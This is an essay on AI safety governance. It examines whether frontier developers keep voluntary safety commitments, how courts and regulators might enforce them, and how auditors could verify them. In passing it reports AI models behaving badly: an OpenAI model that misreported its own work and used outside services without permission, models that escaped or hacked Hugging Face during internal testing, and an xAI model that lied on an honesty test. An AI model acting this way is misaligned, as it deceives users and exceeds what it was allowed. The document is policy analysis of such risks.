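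The order calls the arrangement voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they didn't return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

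In early August, officials met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to review a completed testing framework. The framework has a classified threshold, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

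No lawsuit or yearly audit could have removed a model from the market within days. If the two Anthropic models were dangerous, removing them that quickly may have prevented serious harm. But a developer can't plan for a rule it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials applied it correctly. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would at least come with published criteria and a right to a hearing.

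### Whether governments can be trusted with the job

Secret rules make political misuse hard to rule out. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. That doesn't show that politics influenced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor officials can show whether the company was treated worse than its rivals. Secrecy could also hide favors to a company the president likes.

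Published rules and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. The EU has both, since the Act is public and developers can challenge fines in court. Officials would still have to decide whether a safeguard was good enough, and a government could pressure them during a trade dispute or before an election. A private auditor faces different pressure, mainly from the developer that pays it.

Hiring experts may be the harder problem. New York's AI oversight office is still hiring, and frontier developers can usually pay engineers far more than a government can. Legal access to source code is of little use to an office if nobody there can interpret it. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that a government can build a capable team, since Burnham is now offering the institute's expertise to other countries. But few governments have a comparable institute.

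A public supervisor could hire outside experts, as the AI Office can. They might be the same people who would otherwise work for private auditors, but they would report to the government instead of the developer. The supervisor would still need enough skilled staff of its own to choose those experts well and notice their mistakes.

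## Do developers keep safety commitments when breaking them costs little?

If developers mostly keep their voluntary promises, compulsory audits and fines would add expense but little safety. The evidence suggests that they usually keep promises that suit their business. It is harder to tell whether they keep the expensive ones, partly because many of those concern things outsiders can't see.

### Scoring the White House commitments

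*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it.

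A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports and stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024.

Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is less agreement than it sounds. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, which would cause the same trouble for an auditor or a judge.

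The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time to publish anything.

The average understates how well the leading developers did. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41 percent. Some of those ten build few models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights is poorly suited to them.

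The results for individual indicators are more revealing than the totals:

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the listed types of risk | 2 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
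| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but very few could show that they had kept the commitments that don't attract customers.

Across whole commitments, the companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and video, with an average of 92 percent. Many of them earned those points automatically because they made no audio or video models. Even so, the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent. The weakest commitment was the one on model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but its own company scores rule that out.)

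#### What a low score means

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about how, to keep thieves from learning about its defenses.

Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the companies' low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average score was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. A reward attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that offered one would have good reason to announce it.

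An earlier MIT Technology Review article also makes secrecy a less convincing explanation. Its reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the article described more progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content than on sharing information and on reporting. Companies that had kept their work quiet could have described it to the reporter, at least in outline.

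Some of the high scores are generous, since the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that undercut it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, some companies earned points for things they would have done anyway, and their high scores would be weak evidence of how they would behave if keeping a promise delayed a valuable product.

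### Google's late safety report

Google faced that kind of choice in March 2025, three months after the study's cutoff. On March 25 it let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, without publishing a safety report. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental." PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, gives these dates in its timeline *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

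Google published a six-page report on April 16, three weeks after the release. The report didn't mention any outside testing. On April 28, Google added that outside testers had taken part but didn't name them.

Critics told Fortune (2025) that the missing report broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

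Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments. It said that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. But it had given the institute access only after the model's March release.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on the wording of each commitment. The White House commitments call for a report on each significant new release but set no deadline, so a late report may still comply. The Seoul commitments require a developer to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had tested the model internally before release. Even PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of that commitment.

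PauseAI has a stronger case on another Seoul commitment, under which developers agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help assess risks. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the UK institute had tested the model, and Google didn't answer. Google confirmed the institute's involvement in August, five months after the release. This delay looks much more like a broken promise, though Google could argue that this commitment had no deadline either.

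The lawmakers asked Google to close these gaps by treating a model as deployed once the public can use it, publishing safety reports on a fixed schedule, and naming the outside testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would have prevented Google from avoiding a deadline by calling a public release experimental.

Other developers have relied on similar labels. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model." The label may have been fair, since OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. But when a company decides which of its models are frontier models, it also controls which of its promises apply.

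### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Anthropic openly changed a promise it had made in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from a major developer, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. It set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each. For example, if a model was about to become capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

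On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had. But the old policy would have required it to protect model weights against theft by hostile governments once its models reached a higher capability level, and the new policy only recommends this for the whole industry.

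Anthropic also dropped one of its warning levels. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a higher threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which requires a model to be able to compress two years of progress into one.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. The reports also cover internal-only models that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and reports its progress on them, but says the goals aren't hard commitments.

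#### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have helped, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

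Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US federal government mostly hadn't. Some safeguards for more advanced models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

These reasons stem from a worry that if Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, it could fall behind and lose its influence over how the industry handles safety. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

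It is debatable how firm the old promise was. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in a 2024 revision extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was bound to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

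Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that it was better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow.

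Their argument is reasonable but bad news for anyone who had relied on the promise. A legislator who saw no need for a law because Anthropic had promised to pause would have lost that protection even though Anthropic broke no rule. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's reasoning also supports stronger regulation, and say the company should push harder for it.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions issued by July 8. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had also met two of its published goals, by its own assessment.

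### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

OpenAI withheld a product for safety reasons when no law is known to have required it. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare step for a major developer. OpenAI probably gave up revenue, since the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help.

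Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. If a user asked such a model to organize some files, it might upload them to another company's website without telling the user.

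This and the pause in training that OpenAI reported after the September escape are good evidence that a developer will sometimes make real sacrifices to meet its own standards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI describes safeguards from the first training experiments to public release and says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the agent is weaker evidence that developers will keep promises about catastrophic risks. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, because customers would quickly notice an agent that lied about its work or exceeded its instructions. Almost none of them would notice if a model could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have been very expensive. Supporters of voluntary commitments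 can say that this pressure worked without a law. Supporters of enforcement can reply that it worked because another failure would have hurt OpenAI, and that they want penalties to create the same pressure when there has been no recent scandal.

OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result. Outsiders can't check whether it held earlier models to the same standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its safety framework in August, after an Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking. A company that revises its rules as a model approaches their limits could easily loosen them. But OpenAI was also adding monitoring that used significant computing power, and it shelved a model the following month, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to make its rules easier to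 meet.

### Broken, weakened and vague promises

Suppose a developer promises to run a biological-weapons test before every release. It could break that promise by releasing a model without the test. It could weaken its commitments by deleting the promise from its safety framework in January, then release an untested model in March. Or it could promise only "appropriate testing" from the start, which is too vague to break.

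Compliance audits are a good remedy for broken promises if auditors can see the test logs and breaches lead to penalties. Google's silence about government testing is the closest of these three cases to a broken promise, and reporters could spot it because it was public. If a developer secretly skipped an internal test, outsiders might never find out, so the shortage of proven breaches is weak evidence that developers keep their promises.

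A compliance audit wouldn't help much if the developer had already deleted the promise, because the developer would still be following its current framework exactly. The state laws allow such changes if the developer explains them. Anthropic also keeps a separate document to meet its legal duties, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under those laws.

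Weakening a promise would be harder if a developer had to announce the change 90 days before it took effect, because regulators and customers could object before an untested model came out. A legal minimum standard would be stronger, because the developer couldn't remove it. It would also bind competitors, which would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone.

With the vague promise, someone has to decide what testing is appropriate. A regulator could define it in advance, an outside expert could judge it in an adequacy assessment, or a court could decide after someone was hurt. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Penalties for broken promises discourage companies from giving that much detail, so governments may have to ask for it when they negotiate the commitments. In the Gemini case, a deadline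 for the safety report and a definition of "deployment" would have settled most of the argument.

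## When does breaking a safety commitment become a legal wrong?

If a developer's website says it tests every new model for biological-weapons skills before release, and the developer then releases one without that test, it may have broken the law. Breaking a public promise isn't illegal in itself, so this depends on how the developer worded the promise and who relied on it.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
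|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in many states, customers | The company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers | Fines, refunds, court orders |
| Negligence | Injured people, and sometimes states | The company took too little care, and this caused harm | Compensation, and occasionally punitive damages |
| Contract | Whoever made the contract with the company | The promise was part of the deal, and the company broke it | Usually the money lost |
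| Securities fraud | Investors and federal regulators | The company misled investors about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly | Investors' losses, fines |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | A large developer didn't follow its own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

### False claims to customers

Under Florida law, a company deceives customers if it says or omits something likely to mislead a reasonable customer, to that customer's detriment. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on this rule. Under a rule like this, a state could sue over the skipped test even if nobody misused the model, because customers thought they were buying a tested product.

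It matters whether a commitment describes the present or the future. "We test every model before release" describes what the company does now, so it becomes false when the company skips a test. "We hope to test every model" is a forecast, which deceives people only if the company never meant to do the testing. A published safety framework is usually closer to the first, because it stays on the website and readers take it as a description of current practice.

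The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this reasoning against technology companies for years. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had told users of Apple's Safari browser it wouldn't track them with advertising cookies, then tracked them anyway. The FTC also accused Google of misstating its adherence to an advertising industry code that required members to disclose how they collected and used data. Google had agreed to follow that code voluntarily, much as AI developers signed the White House and Seoul commitments.

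The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the agency usually has to settle for an order telling the company to stop. Such an order can also require the company to destroy algorithms built from unlawfully obtained data, and NTIA cites the case of Everalbum, a photo-storage company, as one example. The FTC accused Everalbum of keeping users' photos after promising to delete them, and made it destroy the facial recognition algorithms it had built with those photos. A developer that skipped a promised safety test would probably not have to destroy its model on the same ground, because it didn't use the false promise to build the model.

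Deception law is less suited to promises about catastrophic risk. Few people choose a chatbot by reading its maker's safety framework, so a developer could argue that the missing biological-weapons test did not affect anyone's decision to subscribe. Testimony from a hospital or bank that asked about safety testing before signing up would give the state much stronger evidence.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

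On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages.

Most of the allegations concern ordinary users. The states say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and of creating rogue models that hacked other companies (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The testing claim is the most relevant to safety commitments because it would make OpenAI liable for what it said about its precautions.

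OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." It also said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July hack of Hugging Face.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, describes New Mexico's case against Meta as the states' model. New Mexico argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and in August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. The $942 million total is far more than SB 53 would allow for even a hundred violations.

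The size of such an award depends on how a court counts violations. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including those where the company should have known it was misleading people. The maximum would be $1 billion if a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled Floridians, but $100,000 if it counted one for each of ten false advertisements.

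The eight states also want court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Platformer cites a Reuters report that the states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models share human values. Such an order would go well beyond making OpenAI keep its promises, and a judge may be reluctant to impose a restriction that no legislature has passed.

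OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. Both are weak defenses against the claim about testing, because that claim concerns what OpenAI told customers, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

A better defense would be that OpenAI never promised what the states say it failed to do. Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed." But "adequate testing" is Florida's phrase, and OpenAI could say it never told customers how long testing would take. Florida would have a much simpler case if OpenAI had publicly promised eight weeks of testing.

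Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI, but gave it only 1 or 2 percent. A numerical promise is easy to check against company records, but OpenAI's 2023 announcement counted only the computing power it had secured by then and spread it over four years. The company might therefore argue that it still had time, although it dissolved the team in 2024. Florida uses this episode to describe Altman's management and doesn't include it in its list of deceptive statements to customers.

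Much of Florida's evidence about testing comes from press reports and former employees. Attorneys general can demand documents once they start investigating, but they first need a reason to investigate, such as an audit report that records a one-week test.

Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and Platformer reports that 42 states led by New York are investigating the company. These cases are at an early stage, and the allegations are not proof that OpenAI broke a safety commitment.

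### Custom and a company's own rules

In a negligence case, the victim sues over an injury, and a broken promise is only evidence that the developer was careless. Even a voluntary promise can affect what a court considers reasonable. Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do. Once experts agree that a precaution makes sense and most of an industry has adopted it, a company that omits it may look careless even if no law requires it. About a dozen developers now have safety frameworks, so a frontier developer without one would have to explain why.

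Following the industry's custom isn't always enough, though. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals decision. Two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs nearby had picked up the weather forecast and taken shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but the court still found the two tugs unfit for the voyage. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged."

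AI developers therefore can't protect themselves just by all adopting the same weak test. If every developer left its agents unmonitored during internal testing, and one of those agents hacked a hospital, a court could find that the whole industry had been careless. But the hospital would have a harder case to prove than the owners of the coal did, because radios were cheap and other tugs had just shown that they worked. The hospital would need an expert to persuade the court that some known form of monitoring would have stopped the agent at a reasonable cost, and the developers might employ most of the experts.

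A developer can also set itself a stricter rule than the rest of the industry follows. Suppose its framework calls for three rounds of attacks by outside testers before release. The developer stops after two, while its competitors do one. An attacker then uses the model to cause a death. The victim's family can usually show the jury the framework as evidence that the developer thought a third round was worth doing. But courts generally don't treat a company's internal rule as the legal standard of care. If two rounds were reasonable, the developer wasn't negligent, even though it broke its own rule.

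Courts have a practical reason not to treat a developer's internal rule as the legal standard. If they did, a developer that did two rounds when its own rule required more would be liable, while a competitor that did one round and had promised nothing might escape liability. Lawyers would then tell companies to drop their strictest rules.

A promise might count for more in two ways. The first is through an old doctrine that someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care, particularly if people rely on it. A town might have such a claim if it can show that it left its own water system unguarded because a developer promised to watch for attacks. Florida argues along these lines in its negligence claim, saying that OpenAI assumed its duties of care voluntarily. A promise to the whole world would be a weak basis for such a claim, because it's hard to show who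 relied on it.

California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, a victim's lawyer could argue that violating one triggers this presumption. The developer would probably reply that the legislature let only the attorney general enforce SB 53. If the victim won that argument, publishing a detailed framework would become much riskier for developers.

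### Promises to customers, governments and investors

A promise is usually binding as a contract only if each side gives something in exchange. The companies that signed the White House commitments received no payment or other agreed benefit, so the government would struggle to sue them for breach of contract. The government would be in a much stronger position as a customer. For example, a defense agency's purchase contract could require the developer to run a named test before supplying each new model, and allow the agency to refuse to pay if the developer skipped it.

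People who merely read a promise on a website generally can't enforce it as a contract. After the September 11 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, and passengers sued, citing the privacy policy on the airline's website. In 2004 a federal judge dismissed their contract claim. The judge treated the policy as a general statement rather than an offer, and noted that the passengers didn't claim to have read it. Someone who subscribed to a chatbot without opening its maker's safety framework would have the same problem. The terms of service may also cap the subscriber's damages at a small sum.

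Investors, by contrast, complain that they paid too much for their shares because the company misled them. They don't need a contract containing the promise, but they do need a statement definite enough for a reasonable investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's investors sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over violations of the company's published ethics code. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2017 because it saw the code as aspirational, not as a guarantee that executives would follow it. Courts call a company's vague praise of itself "puffery," and "Safety is core to our mission" would probably qualify.

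Investors have had more success suing over specific safety claims. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people, and the company's share price fell. Investors sued, saying Massey had misled them about safety, including by publishing misleading injury rates, and in 2012 a federal judge let their case go ahead. If an AI developer told investors "we completed every test in our safety framework", that claim would be more like an injury rate than an ethics code.

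This route will matter more if frontier developers sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reported that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing and would have to disclose the Florida lawsuit as a risk to investors. Anti-fraud law already covers private share sales, but a public company publishes more statements and has many more shareholders who can sue over them. However, any money from a securities case would go to shareholders, not to people harmed by the model itself.

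### Breaking a published framework in California

Under SB 53, breaking a safety commitment is itself a violation. The act also bans misleading statements about compliance, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The first public dispute came within weeks of the act taking effect.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this category required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said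 it needed the safeguards only when a model with high cyber risk could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts.

OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led world rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

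A court would have to decide how to interpret an unclear sentence that the defendant wrote. In contract cases, judges often interpret such a sentence against its author. But when a state wants to fine someone, judges are more likely to insist on fair warning of what the law prohibits. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report that came out with the model, which helps show that it wasn't hiding anything. Clarifying the framework before it had a finished model to sell would have been far more convincing.

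California's attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face hack in July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the model involved seemed to have passed an even higher threshold, "critical," at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development can continue. Fortune (2026) reported both allegations. In August, a coalition of attorneys general led by Iowa said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. The coalition asked the company to preserve its records and to stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General.

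California then sued OpenAI in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

Other developers have also relied on the wording of their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two examples from the Midas Project's point of view. In one, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a standard honesty test. A week after publishing the framework in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but if a large developer did the same today, the attorney general could ask a court whether its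 framework contained such an exception.

Google's framework promised new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance." In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had run additional ones. If it did, it may have kept the promise while leaving outsiders unable to tell.

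### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

All these routes, like compliance audits, penalize definite promises more than vague ones. The xAI case was easy to describe because the framework contained a number. If the framework had promised only to "consider honesty before release", prosecutors, customers and investors would have had almost nothing to base a case on.

Anthropic provides the best evidence that companies respond by promising less. It published its separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher writes that this document is much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and sets out levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. Anthropic more likely made this choice to limit its legal exposure than out of opposition to SB 53, which it had endorsed.

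This is one company's decision, as told by a critic, and it doesn't show that enforcement made Anthropic less safe. The company kept publishing the longer policy and could still follow it. It dropped its promise to pause development from that voluntary document, where SB 53's fines probably didn't apply, and gave other reasons for doing so. Google likewise abandoned its pledge on AI weapons without any threat of fines for breaking it. Companies can weaken their promises with or without enforcement, so supporters of voluntary commitments would need to show that penalties make companies do so faster.

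Keeping two documents also does not protect a company from consumer protection law. If Anthropic tells customers that it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, that law applies to the statement as a public claim about its conduct, whether or not SB 53 does. The company could avoid this risk by saying less in public, but it would then lose whatever business its reputation for safety brings in.

Legislators can discourage vague commitments by setting minimum contents for safety frameworks. If the law requires every framework to name its biological-weapons tests and the result that would stop a release, a developer gains nothing by leaving them out. Gallagher suggests following American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees the private board that writes the standards. A similar board for AI could revise a test faster than a legislature could, but its members would need to understand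 the models and not work for the companies building them.

SB 53 offers a milder remedy by requiring developers to publish their reasons for changes, but those reasons can themselves be false. If a developer said it had dropped a test because the test no longer worked, but internal emails showed that the real reason was to meet a launch date, it could face a deception claim for the explanation.

An adequacy assessment would address the vague wording before anyone had to argue about it in court. An assessor reading OpenAI's framework in January 2026 could have asked whether a model with high cyber risk needed the extra safeguards if it couldn't work alone for long periods. OpenAI would then have had to answer before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready to sell, and the assessor could have said so publicly if the answer left too much risk.

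## Can an outside auditor tell whether a commitment was kept?

An outside auditor with good access can usually tell whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run. It is much harder to tell whether the test was good enough to reveal a danger, or whether the developer has a riskier model that the auditor never saw.

### Auditing one promise from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises to test every major release before launch for dangerous cyber capabilities, such as breaking into other companies' computers. At the end of the year, an auditor has to decide whether the developer kept that promise.

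The auditor starts by settling what the promise means. "Major release" might cover only models with a new name, or also large updates to old ones. "Launch" might mean the public release or the day the company's staff start using the model. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, so a developer could keep a promise about public releases and still have an accident like that one. If the safety framework doesn't define these words, the auditor and the developer should agree on definitions before anyone looks at the evidence, so that the developer can't later classify an untested model as a minor release.

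The auditor then chooses criteria for judging whether the developer kept the promise. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the auditor can apply the framework's own wording, turn it into a checklist of specific controls, or rate how well developed each company process is. A checklist suits this promise. For each release, it might require a test report that staff finished before launch, proof that they tested the same version they launched, and a signature from someone with the power to stop the launch.

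Next, the auditor negotiates access, using the checklist to determine what to ask for. The developer may have good reason to withhold some information, such as the design of an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says the auditor should count a refusal without good reason against the developer, as financial auditing standards allow.

Each kind of evidence would answer part of the question:

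| Evidence | What it could confirm | What might stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| List of releases, compared with public announcements and computing records | Which models needed a test | Whether the developer has models that appear in none of these |
| Test logs and the stored model files | When each test finished, and on which version | Whether someone altered the logs |
| Launch checklists and messages about the launch | Who saw the results before approving it | What people agreed in conversation |
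| Private interviews with testers, security staff and product managers | Whether daily practice matched the paperwork | What staff were afraid to say |
| Repeat tests | Whether the reported scores are accurate | Skills that the test doesn't bring out |

The auditor can easily check dates for every model, but repeating tests takes much more work, so the auditor would probably repeat only some of them. Suppose the developer released 40 models and staff made up the results for two. If the auditor retests ten models at random, the chance of missing both is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56 percent. Retesting 30 models would cut that chance to about 6 percent.

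The result of a repeat test also depends on how the auditor sets it up. If the developer reported that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks and the auditor gets 14, the difference is probably chance. But an auditor who gives the model better tools and more time might get 30. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* summarizes OpenAI's guide to outside evaluations, which explains that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and budget it is given. The developer in this example would pass a compliance audit but should fail an adequacy assessment.

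The auditor's opinion should go no further than the evidence. "We found a test dated before launch for all 40 releases on the company's list" is a much safer conclusion than "the company tests every model." It is often easier to show that the developer broke its promise, because a single launch without a test is enough.

The developer can correct factual errors before the auditor publishes its report. The public version might leave out which hacking tasks the model completed, but it should name any model that missed its test. If one did, the developer could test it immediately and change its launch software to block any model without a finished test report. The auditor would then try to launch an untested model to see whether the block works.

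### Four levels of confidence

Two auditors could both report finding no problems, even if one read documents for a week and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence to place in such a finding. Brundage leads AVERI, the auditing institute that supports the FRONTIER Act, and many of the paper's other contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI.

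| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | "We found no evidence that this system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Several systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff from across the company | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its launch rules | Problems outside the sample, or careful concealment |
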